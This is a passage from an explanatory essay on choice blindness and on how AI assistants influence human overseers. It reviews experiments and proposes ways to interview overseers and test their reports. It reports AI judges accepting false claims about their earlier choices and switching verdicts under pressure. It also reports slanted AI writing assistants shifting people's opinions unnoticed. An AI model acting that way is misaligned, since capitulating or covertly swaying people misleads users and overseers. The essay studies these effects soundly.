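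Eleven people made all the objections, which covered 9% of the swaps. The other 39 did not object to any of their four swaps. Wu then sorted the 200 justifications by which response each one seemed to draw on.

| What the justification drew on | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the displayed response was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| The response the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
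| The response on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

One of the 42 involved the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant had chosen a response explaining that Venus shines in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the devil. The page then showed the other response, which said only that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate for saying how bright Lucifer is, a detail that was not in the response they had chosen.

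Cases like this are the clearest confabulations, and they make up about a fifth of the total. A larger share of the justifications fitted the response the person had really chosen. Wu attributes these to implicit memory, but some may come from people who noticed the swap and described their real choice. Others may fit by accident, since two answers to the same question often have much in common. Sorting the justifications from ordinary trials in the same way would show how often a reason happens to fit the wrong response.

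Language models did most of the sorting. Two of them checked each justification for an objection and agreed every time, but under their strict rule, a participant who criticised the displayed response without saying that it was the wrong one counted as having missed the swap. Deciding which response a justification drew on was harder. Four models sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results by hand. Three more models then reviewed those that seemed to draw on the displayed response, and 13 justifications changed category, which is a lot compared with the 42 that remained.

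Wu's experiment did not test whether participants' wish to do what the researcher expected could explain the result. Wu rules out this explanation by citing the small comparison of autistic and non-autistic adults. Only people with an approval rating of at least 95% on Prolific could take part, and the page checked that they had written enough. Someone who noticed the wrong response might well have written a plausible sentence and moved on. Wu could have tested this simply by giving half the participants a button for reporting mistakes.

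The sample was also small. Wu's 95% interval for the objection rate is about 6% to 14%, but the calculation treats the 200 trials as if they came from 200 people. Each person contributed four trials, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

### The labels were right

Wu concludes that how companies collect people's preferences affects the data used to train AI systems, in ways those people cannot detect. That may be true, but the swaps are not evidence for it. The program recorded each choice before it displayed the wrong response, so the swaps did not change the recorded labels. The experiment does show that people's justifications can be unreliable.

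The same problem affects Wu's argument that noticing the swap but saying nothing harms the company as much as missing it, since this experiment produced no wrong label. A company would get a wrong label if it displayed the wrong choice, asked people to confirm it, and then replaced the original. Wu acknowledges that standard annotation collects only the choice and that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen.

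The finding matters more to a company that uses judges' written reasons to train a model or check labels. It would also matter if defending the wrong response changed judges' later choices, as it did in studies of faces and political opinions, but Wu did not test this.

Wu also found that participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of the pairs may have had no clearly better response. If so, participants had only weak preferences and could easily have missed a swap. But two people who disagree about a close case may each be reporting their own preference correctly.

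Wu also tested how wrong labels affect training by randomly flipping some of the labels used to train reward models (models that predict people's ratings). With 10% of the labels flipped, a reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a company could easily overlook the damage. The average gap between its scores for better and worse responses shrank faster. It halved with about 16% of labels flipped for one model and 33% for a larger one.

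With half of the labels flipped, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses worked no better than picking one at random. This was inevitable because labels flipped at random half the time contain no information. These results help show how much harm wrong labels do, but they can't be combined with the 91% of swaps that passed without objection to estimate how many labels are wrong.

### Advice about a runaway trolley

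Nobody knows why Wu's participants preferred the responses they chose. Other researchers have controlled the influence on their participants by randomly assigning the advice each one received.

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers and one of two well-known dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

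People's judgments followed the advice in both dilemmas. In the bridge case, the advice even determined which side the majority took. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

The researchers then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. Many of them may have been right. If the advice changed the minds of 20 people in 100, the other 80 would have judged the same way without it.

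The researchers assigned the advice at random, so without it the groups should have judged about the same on average. To work out how each person claimed they would have judged without the advice, the researchers reversed the judgments of those who said they would have judged differently. If people could tell how the advice had affected them, this should have removed the difference between the groups. But the adjusted judgments still followed the advice, and in three of four comparisons the difference was not measurably smaller than before. So the fifth of participants who admitted an influence do not seem to have been mainly the people the advice had swayed.

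The study recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767, leaving out everyone who could not later identify both the adviser and the advice. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance, but it could still distort the result. If people remember advice better when they agree with it, those who remained would tend to agree with their advice even if it had influenced nobody.

Participants were less sure about other people, with only 67% thinking others would have judged the same without advice. An interviewer might therefore learn something by asking Ruth how the assistant affects her colleagues, though her answer would be a theory about them rather than a memory of her own thinking.

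ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2022, and even early results varied by topic. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice affected some decisions beyond moral ones but not others, particularly not those based on negative emotions.

### A writing assistant with an opinion

An assistant that finishes a person's sentences can influence her without offering anything she would recognise as advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers set the assistant up to argue either that social media is good or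 that it is bad.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Both assistants moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider a small effect. When the researchers asked participants whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, 34% of those who already shared its opinion said yes, as did about 20% of the others.

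These figures alone don't establish Jakesch and colleagues' conclusion that people were often unaware of the influence. A rise from 35% to 45% could mean that the assistant changed the answers of only 10 people in 100, in which case more people reported an influence than changed their answer. The average also doesn't show whose answers changed.

People who already agreed with the assistant reported its influence more often, though they had less reason to change their minds. They had also accepted more of its suggestions, so they may have been reporting how much of its text they used, which is easier to remember than a small change of opinion.

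There is stronger evidence that people failed to notice the assistant's bias. Of the complete sentences it suggested, 86% supported the side the researchers had chosen. Only 10% of the people who shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who didn't share it, noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. If Ruth is already inclined to accept an answer, an assistant that always argues for acceptance may seem fair to her.

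To find out who had already shared the assistant's opinion, the researchers asked people at the end what they had thought before they began. These recollections also differed slightly depending on the assistant. As with the students who read about spanking, the influence seems to have changed both people's views and their memories of their earlier views.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since run two more experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, an assistant based on GPT-3.5 favoured standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, people who used it ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker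 effect.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and topics such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't rely on people's memory of them. Opinions moved from these starting points towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not.

Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Their denials are harder to reconcile with the measured effect than the answers in the 2023 study. If fewer than half of the people in the first experiment had been influenced, they would have had to move by about one point on average to produce the overall shift. That is possible on a five-point scale, but it seems more likely that some of those who denied being influenced had moved too.

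### Learning a machine's bias

Having Ruth judge each case before she sees the assistant's verdict might protect her from its bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people who work in this order still pick up a machine's bias. In one experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw the answer of an AI system biased towards "sad" and could change their own.

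The faces were sad on average in exactly half of the trials. Before working with the AI, people called them sad 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they called them sad in 56.3% of their first answers, rising to 61.4% by the last block. They gave each first answer before seeing the AI's answer for that trial, so they had learned the bias from earlier trials.

Another experiment also measured awareness. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right, first alone and then with each of three algorithms in turn. One algorithm was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high, and one made random errors that were as large on average as the second's. Again people gave their own estimate first. They also decided how much weight to give the algorithm's answer before seeing it.

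| | How far people's own estimates were too high | Average error | Influence people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.6 points | 15.0 points | |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.3 points | 13.5 points | Highest |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.7 points | 14.7 points | Lower |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.2 points | 14.4 points | Lower |

Glickman and Sharot calculate that the biased algorithm increased people's bias about as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy. But people said the biased algorithm influenced them much less.

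This comparison depends on putting bias and accuracy on a common scale. People may also have understood "influence" to mean the weight they had chosen to give each algorithm. In that case, they could have been right about the weight while failing to notice what they had learned.

Comparing the biased algorithm with the noisy one avoids the problem of the common scale. The biased one pushed people's estimates upwards and the noisy one had no detectable effect, but people reported about the same influence from both. Their reports seem to have followed how good they thought the algorithm was. Ruth might likewise attribute her verdicts to the assistant where she trusts it and overlook what she has picked up from its mistakes.

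The effects on judgments of the dots were small, about two points on a 100-point scale, and a person could hardly notice a change of that size in her own judgments. In a later experiment with only the biased algorithm, participants' bias grew with practice and averaged about five points. A log of an overseer's verdicts could show such a drift across hundreds of cases, even if no single verdict looked odd.

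### When people do recognise an influence

People sometimes acknowledge that an AI system has influenced them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants talked to a language model about American politics or AI policy for ten minutes on average, and 44% said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Individual opinions before and after the conversation differed by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that difference would arise if people just answered the same questions twice, so it's unclear whether 44% is too high or too low. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report obvious and plausible causes correctly. A conversation is that kind of cause for a changed opinion, but a suggested phrase is easier to overlook.

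*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) offers better evidence of awareness. An AI adviser changed people's decisions when it personalised its advice to their context, and these people also reported more influence. Their average rating rose from 4.46 to 5.20. They did not rate the adviser as more intelligent or its advice as more correct, so they weren't just rating it higher on everything. They might still have guessed that personal advice must have affected them. Asking observers to guess how much each kind of advice influenced people would help to rule that out.

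Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared reported and actual influence case by case. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with an AI-written summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. Participants rated each product before seeing either source and again after each one, which showed which source had changed their rating more. They then ranked the sources by how helpful they had been.

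In about 67% of cases, people gave the higher rank to whichever source, the reviews or the summary, had more effect on their willingness to buy. In 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had more effect, and in only 5% did they make the opposite mistake.

Participants scored 67%, which is close to what they would have scored by always answering "the reviews". Most people preferred the reviews, and the reviews usually did have the larger effect. The paper reports that the summary had the larger effect about 28% of the time, but its other figures imply about 39%. Always answering "the reviews" would therefore have scored about 72% or 61%, slightly above or slightly below the participants' score.

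They had some awareness of the influence, since they tended to rank each source higher when it had moved them more, but the correlations were weak (0.22 to 0.25). Wang and colleagues also asked about helpfulness, and a person may reasonably call a summary unhelpful while admitting that it swayed her.

The AI summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews than after. Ruth is likewise more exposed to the influence of her assistant's summary if she sees it before she has read the case.

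### Do warnings make people more aware?

In the second writing experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, which is to tell people that the AI may be biased. They warned some participants before they started and told others afterwards. According to Dolan, neither reduced the shift in their opinions. An interviewer who tells Ruth that her assistant favours acceptance shouldn't expect her to return to the verdict she would have given without the assistant.

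Warnings have worked better in other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from the colours of cells. An AI with a systematic bias helped them with 60 images, and then they judged 25 alone. People warned about AI errors picked up less of the bias. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them that it was right 80% of the time. But even the warned participants made more mistakes than people who had worked without the AI.

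The difference may be that these participants could check the AI's answer by looking at the cells. A writer who knows that her assistant is biased still cannot check what her opinion would have been without the assistant. Ruth is in between, since she can compare the assistant's argument with the guideline, but the guideline is vague.

A warning can also block a helpful influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people talked to ChatGPT about a misconception they held. Those who had been led to see ChatGPT as politically biased were less willing to give up the misconception.

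All of these experiments measure whether a warning reduces the influence. A person might resist an influence without knowing how strong it was, or know about it and still be unable to undo it. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) measured awareness itself. Some students answered reasoning questions, consulted ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. Others did the same but received a short prompt to reflect before the final answer. Ren compared how much the students thought they had relied on ChatGPT with their reliance as measured by their answers and chat logs.

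The two matched better with the prompt, at 0.59 on Ren's index compared with 0.41 without it. Students who reflected also accepted fewer of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations (40%) than the others did (62%).

This is the most encouraging result for an interviewer, but the prompt changed how students used the advice as well as what they knew about their use of it. Perhaps they became better at noticing their reliance on ChatGPT, or perhaps they relied on it more deliberately, which made their reliance easier to report. The study also took place at a single university, and the prompt came within minutes of the advice. The result doesn't show that asking Ruth to reflect in September would help her recognise what influenced her in July.

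### Would an AI judge do better?

Some companies use language models instead of people to compare AI responses. Wu tested whether 15 such models would accept a choice they had not made. Each model compared two responses and explained its preference. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the models accepted the false statement in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models did far better than the people in Wu's experiment, but their task was easier because the earlier answer was still in the conversation. A model could look up what it had chosen, as Ruth could if she had the log open.

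Wu then had the models give only their choice in the first answer, without a reason. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four of the 15 models. Wu's summary of the paper highlights DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 52%, but six models still rejected nearly every false statement and one did better than before. Several models therefore seem to have relied on their written reasons to recognise their choice, even though they could still read the choice itself.

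A model that rejected a false statement could still abandon its choice. When Wu correctly stated a model's preference but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched in 91% of cases. Newer models have since overtaken all 15 tested, so these rates may not describe the AI judges that companies use now.

The causes of a verdict are easier to find when the judge is an AI. A developer can give a model the same case twice, once with an assistant's argument and once without, with no memory carried between the runs. Nobody can do that with Ruth. A single pair of runs may not be enough, though, because a model's verdict can vary by chance. ChatGPT gave Krügel and his colleagues opposite advice on essentially the same question, even though they started a new conversation each time.

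## How could an interview with an overseer be designed and checked?

Ruth's employer can make her explanations more informative and measure their accuracy, even though nobody can rerun her September verdict without the assistant. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have mostly studied separately, and nobody has tested all of it on overseers.

1. Ask for a reason when the overseer gives her verdict. She enters the verdict first and then adds a line about what she was thinking, because people report their thoughts best while they still remember them, and because listing reasons beforehand can shift a judgment.
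2. Check the old record before showing it to her, since people who explain a false record may come to agree with it.
3. Show her the case again without the old verdict or the assistant's note, and ask what she would decide now. People who have already stated their present view are less likely to express it as a change.
4. Ask what she would have decided without the assistant, because this wording got the direction of an effect right more often than a direct question about change. She hasn't seen her old verdict yet, so she can't simply repeat it.
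5. Show her the old verdict and invite her to dispute it, because people often notice an error and say nothing.
6. Ask how she came to her present view without suggesting a cause, because people tend to accept a plausible cause once somebody mentions it.
7. Have a colleague who knows only the cases guess what caused each change. His guesses are the baseline that her answers have to beat.

ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, supports the first step by advising organisations to log what human reviewers considered when they made their final decision. The guidance is about people who review automated decisions, but the same kind of log would help Ruth's interviewer. If she had written in March that any dose counts as personal advice, he could compare that with her packet argument. A reason written in March may still be a confabulation, but events in July can't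 have influenced it.

The interviewer should ask the overseer about the assistant's influence on her, because asking whether she likes or trusts it may miss that influence, as it would have with the personalised advice in *Annie, Are You Okay?*.

### Questions that take the record for granted

An accident in a German survey shows how easily an interviewer can get people to accept a false record. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) describes the survey, which asks households every year about a state benefit. One year, because of a processing error, interviewers told some people that at their last interview they had reported still receiving the benefit, and asked how long it had continued. These people had actually said that the benefit had already ended.

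Official payment records showed that the reminder was false for 280 households. In 64% of these households, the respondent did not correct it. The respondents were talking about their own income, which most people care about more than a stranger's photograph.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain their answers. People who seemed bored, rounded their figures or often said "don't know" were no more likely to accept the false reminder. People with a complicated history were more likely to accept it. Among those who had gone on and off the benefit at least twice in about a year, 84% accepted it, compared with 60% of the others. An overseer who has judged hundreds of similar answers also has a complicated history, and so may also be more likely to accept a false reminder.

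The error also affected what people said about the present. Of those who accepted the false reminder, 12% then gave the wrong answer about whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1% of those who corrected it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how well they remembered dates.

The interviewers assumed the reminder was right and didn't ask, so anyone who wanted to correct it had to interrupt. Asking Ruth "You rejected this answer in March, so what changed?" would put her in the same position. Her interviewer could instead tell her that the log shows a rejection and ask whether that is right, wrong or something she can't remember. Eggs and Jäckle did not compare different wordings, so we don't know how much this would help, but being able to say she doesn't remember would at least give her an alternative to agreeing.

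### Thirty students and a photograph face down

A more ambitious approach is to help people remember the moment of choosing before they explain it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* by repeating the card trick with 30 management and engineering students. As in the original experiment, each student was to face three swaps.

For two of the swaps, the experimenter followed the usual procedure and asked the student to look carefully at the wrong photograph and say why they had chosen it. For the other, he handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before they could turn it over.

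The researchers call this guided interview an elicitation interview, and it follows strict rules. The interviewer first asks the student to return in memory to the moment of choosing, and to hear the question and see the two faces again as they were. Then he asks what happened, and what happened next. He never asks "why", because that invites a justification. If the student says they looked at the eyes first, he asks how they looked at them, and whether they also saw the rest of the face. If the student starts talking about their taste in general, he brings them back to this one choice.

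One student, Rodolphe, had taken two seconds to decide. In the interview he described noticing black hair against white skin, then the eyes, then the shape of the jaw, "from top to bottom". The guided interviews produced 2,900 words on average, compared with 208 for the ordinary explanations.

| When students noticed the swap | After the ordinary question | After the guided interview |
|---|---|---|
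| On seeing the photograph again | 5 (10%) | 8 (32%) |
| At the end, naming the right picture at once | 4 (8%) | 9 (36%) |
| At the end, with more help or less certainty | 7 (15%) | 3 (12%) |
| Never | 32 (67%) | 5 (20%) |
| Total swaps | 48 | 25 |

Students noticed 80% of the swaps after a guided interview and 33% after the ordinary question. (The paper gives the number of guided reports as 24 in some places and 25 in others.) The long delay in the guided trials should have made the swaps harder to notice. The students also hadn't studied the faces more carefully in those trials, since they didn't know which choice would lead to a long interview and decided about equally fast in both conditions. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the difference arose when the students reported their choices. This is good evidence that people can remember more about a choice than they use when somebody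 just asks them why they made it.

It is less clear that the guidance made the difference, because the guided interview also hid the photograph. Students who answered the ordinary question could look at the wrong face and describe it, while those in the guided interview had only their memory of the two faces. Hiding the photograph may have helped by itself. A third condition could have tested this by having students describe the hidden face without any special technique.

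The long interview also made one trial stand out, so when the experimenter revealed at the end that he had swapped some photographs, a student might reasonably have suspected the one from the half-hour interview. Counting only the swaps that students noticed when they turned the photograph over avoids this problem. The detection rates are then 32% and 10%, which is still a large difference, but it is based on 13 detections.

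The interviewer had performed the swap, so he knew which photographs were wrong. The researchers defend this by pointing out that the original experimenters did the same and that transcripts would show if he had suggested any features of the face. They also argue that it makes no sense to stop an interviewer from wanting the student to remember, because that is the purpose of the method. But an interviewer who hopes for a result can press harder without naming any feature, and a transcript doesn't fully record his tone or expression.

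The experiment measured whether students could recognise the face they had chosen. Even if the guidance helped them do so, Petitmengin and colleagues go too far in inferring that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable too. A student can remember a woman's earrings perfectly without knowing whether the earrings affected the choice. The researchers suggest a useful check, which is to compare a student's account of where they looked with a recording of their eye movements.

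Long, coherent descriptions don't guarantee that a person will notice the swap either. The paper discusses four students who missed it after a guided interview, and three of them had given particularly detailed and consistent accounts. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) concede in *On the possibility and reality of introspection* that a single person's report may be flawed if others take it as a complete and objective account of her mental processes.

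For an overseer, the method seems most promising soon after a verdict. An interviewer could ask Ruth to think back to when she opened the case and say what she read first and whether she had reached a view before opening the assistant's note. The interviewer could then compare her answers about the order of events with the times in the log. Six months later, she may have no memory of that moment, and the interviewer's patient questions might encourage her to invent one.

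### Measuring accuracy by assigning the cause

None of these steps shows how often overseers identify an influence correctly. To find out, the employer has to create an influence and then see whether the overseers report it.

Researchers could return old cases to the overseers with a new note from the assistant. A random half of the cases would get a slanted note, which argues against the overseer's earlier verdict, and the rest would get a neutral note, which only summarises the case. The notes should otherwise be as alike as possible. Wang and colleagues did something similar with Amazon's summaries of customer reviews, reversing the judgments but keeping the sentence structure. For example, a camera's autofocus was "fast" in one version and "slow" in the other.

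The interviewer should not know which note the overseer saw, and should ask the same questions, after the same delay, as in a real interview. What people remember after ten minutes is weak evidence of what they remember after six months.

The figures in this example are invented. Each group has 1,000 cases. Overseers change 300 verdicts in the slanted group and 180 in the neutral group. When the interviewer asks about the changes, the overseers blame the note for 54 of the 300 changes in the slanted group and 18 of the 180 in the neutral group.

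Because the notes were assigned to cases at random, about 180 verdicts in the slanted group would have changed even with a neutral note. The slant therefore accounts for the other 120, or 40% of the 300, though nobody can tell which verdicts those are.

In the neutral group, overseers blamed the note for 10% of their changes. If overseers in the slanted group blamed it at the same rate for the 180 changes they would have made anyway, those changes account for 18 of the 54 reports. The other 36 would then come from the 120 changes that the slant caused.

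| Changed verdicts in the slanted group | Blamed the note | Did not blame it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the slant | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Would have happened anyway | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| All | 54 | 246 | 300 |

Overseers thus blame the note for 30% of the changes that the slant caused and 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3. Before the interview, the chance that the slant caused a change in this group is 40%. If the overseer blames the note, the chance rises to 36 in 54, or 67%. If she doesn't, it falls only to 84 in 246, or 34%.

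An employer who counted how often overseers blamed the note would conclude that it caused 18% of the changes, less than half the true share. The individual reports are still useful, because a change that an overseer blames on the note is about twice as likely to be due to the slant as a change she doesn't blame on it.

These numbers are somewhat uncertain even if the method is sound. With 1,000 cases in each group, the 95% interval for the estimate of 120 runs from about 83 to 157, and it would be wider if a few overseers judged most of the cases. For even this much precision, each member of a team of ten would have to judge 200 old cases.

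### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the slanted note never prevents a change, but an overseer who was about to change her verdict might find the note pushy and keep her original view. It also assumes that overseers who would have changed their verdict anyway blame the note equally often in both groups, but they might blame a slanted note more often because it is easier to notice and resent. The next table shows what happens to the same results if either assumption fails.

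| | Both assumptions hold | The slanted note also prevents 30 changes | A slanted note attracts false blame 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes caused by the slant | 120 of 300 (40%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Caused changes that overseers report | 36 (30%) | 39 (26%) | 18 (15%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| Chance that the slant was the cause if she blames the note | 67% | 72% | 33% |
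| The same if she doesn't | 34% | 45% | 41% |

If the note prevents 30 changes, only 150 of the 180 would have happened anyway, so the slant must have caused the other 150. The employer would have underestimated the slant's effect, but the overseers' reports would still be informative.

A higher rate of false blame does much more damage. If overseers wrongly blame a slanted note 20% of the time, 36 of the 54 reports are false, and blaming the note becomes slight evidence that it was not the cause. The reports are already uninformative at a rate of 18%. A fairly small error in the assumed rate can therefore make a useful interview useless, and researchers can't detect the error from the neutral group because nobody in it saw a slanted note.

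A third group of overseers would help. They would get a note that is just as slanted but so badly argued that it changes hardly any verdicts. When they blamed the note for a verdict, they would almost always be wrong, so the employer could use the rate at which they blamed it in place of the 10%. That rate would be imperfect, because people may find it easier to dismiss a bad argument than a good one.

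The colleague who guesses the causes could read the notes and blame the ones that look slanted, without knowing anything about how a particular overseer thinks. If he blamed them as often as the overseers did, his ratio would also be 3. That would suggest that the overseers had noticed the slant, but not necessarily its effect on them.

Even a well-measured ratio applies only to the kind of influence the employer tested, so a ratio measured for notes that argue openly may not hold for summaries that leave out facts.

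### Deceiving people at work

An experiment with slanted notes deceives the overseers. Choice blindness researchers routinely deceive participants too, but those participants are volunteers who can leave. Wu's participants consented to a study without knowing about the swaps. Afterwards they read a full written explanation and could withdraw their data, though none did. An employee may not feel free to refuse, and if she learns that her employer gave her misleading notes, she may distrust both the assistant and the next interviewer.

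The ICO, a regulator, suggests that organisations consider "mystery shopping", in which they deliberately give human reviewers misleading information, but its suggestion doesn't mean the reviewers have consented. An employer could compromise by telling overseers in advance that some of their cases will be tests, asking for their consent, and explaining each test afterwards. The announcement would probably make overseers warier of every note, just as doubts about the experimenter made students more willing to report swaps. This matters less if the employer keeps the announcement in force permanently, because overseers would then be equally wary in their ordinary work.

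The employer also has to keep the test verdicts away from the AI system. In the invented example, the slanted notes changed 120 verdicts, and training the chatbot on those verdicts would teach it the same slant.

After a test, overseers should have a chance to judge the case again. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows one way to do this. People chose a book with the help of an AI system and decided whether to keep it or take a dollar. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, named the sponsored books and let people decide again. In the groups the AI had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. Some people changed their minds, but the small drop doesn't show whether the others wanted the book or were still influenced by the sales talk.

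A guided interview can take longer than judging dozens of cases, which is another reason to use interviews selectively. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), recommends more formal oversight where an automated decision puts people at high risk and allows lighter methods elsewhere. Following this advice, an employer might hold long interviews about drug doses but ask for only a written line about recipes.

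### Answers that are safe to give

Ruth also has a reason to talk about the guideline instead of answering honestly if "the assistant persuaded me" sounds like a failure to do her job. *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a summary of EU guidance by the law firm Fox Rothschild, includes the advice that operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. An employer could apply this to interviews by keeping them out of performance reviews and having someone other than Ruth's manager conduct them.

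In the invented example, suppose fear stops half of the overseers in each group who would have blamed the note from saying so. Overseers now blame it for 27 of the 300 changes and 9 of the 180. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so each report is as informative as before, but there are half as many reports. The employer learns even less from silence, since the chance that the slant caused an unreported change is now 37%.

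Overseers may also have the opposite incentive. If they can excuse a mistake by blaming the assistant, they will blame it for more changes that it didn't cause, which makes each report less informative. So the employer needs to make sure that overseers aren't punished for honest answers and don't benefit from giving one particular answer. He can't do this by paying them for correct answers, because even in the experiment he doesn't know which individual changes the slant caused.

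### Causes that nobody had listed

An experiment can measure the effect of a slanted note only if somebody has thought to test for it. In an interview, Ruth might mention a problem nobody else has thought of, such as the assistant's note covering the last line of the answer on her screen, where the warning to see a doctor often appears. She can report this without any special insight into her own mind. Her employer can check the screen, then move the note in a random half of the cases to see whether verdicts change.

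She may also supply facts that the log leaves out, such as a supervisor's remark in a meeting that package-leaflet information was fine. Her colleagues can say whether he made the remark. If they confirm that he did, the employer has a specific lead but still has to find out whether the remark changed her verdict.

Interviews are particularly good at finding unclear rules. Ruth's packet argument shows that a careful reader can think "personal medical advice" does not cover a dose printed on every packet. If another overseer thinks any dose is personal once a user asks for it, the guideline is unclear, whatever caused either verdict. The employer can learn this from how the two overseers read the guideline now, without relying on anyone's memory of a change.

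Survey researchers similarly ask people how they understand a draft question, a method called cognitive interviewing. Lenzner et al. (2022) found that these interviews identified real problems with questions, but that the revisions did not necessarily improve the data. They recommend further rounds of interviews and a test of whether each revised question is better. Ruth's employer could rewrite the rule about medical advice, give half of the overseers the old version and the rest the new one, and compare how often the overseers in each half agree with one another.
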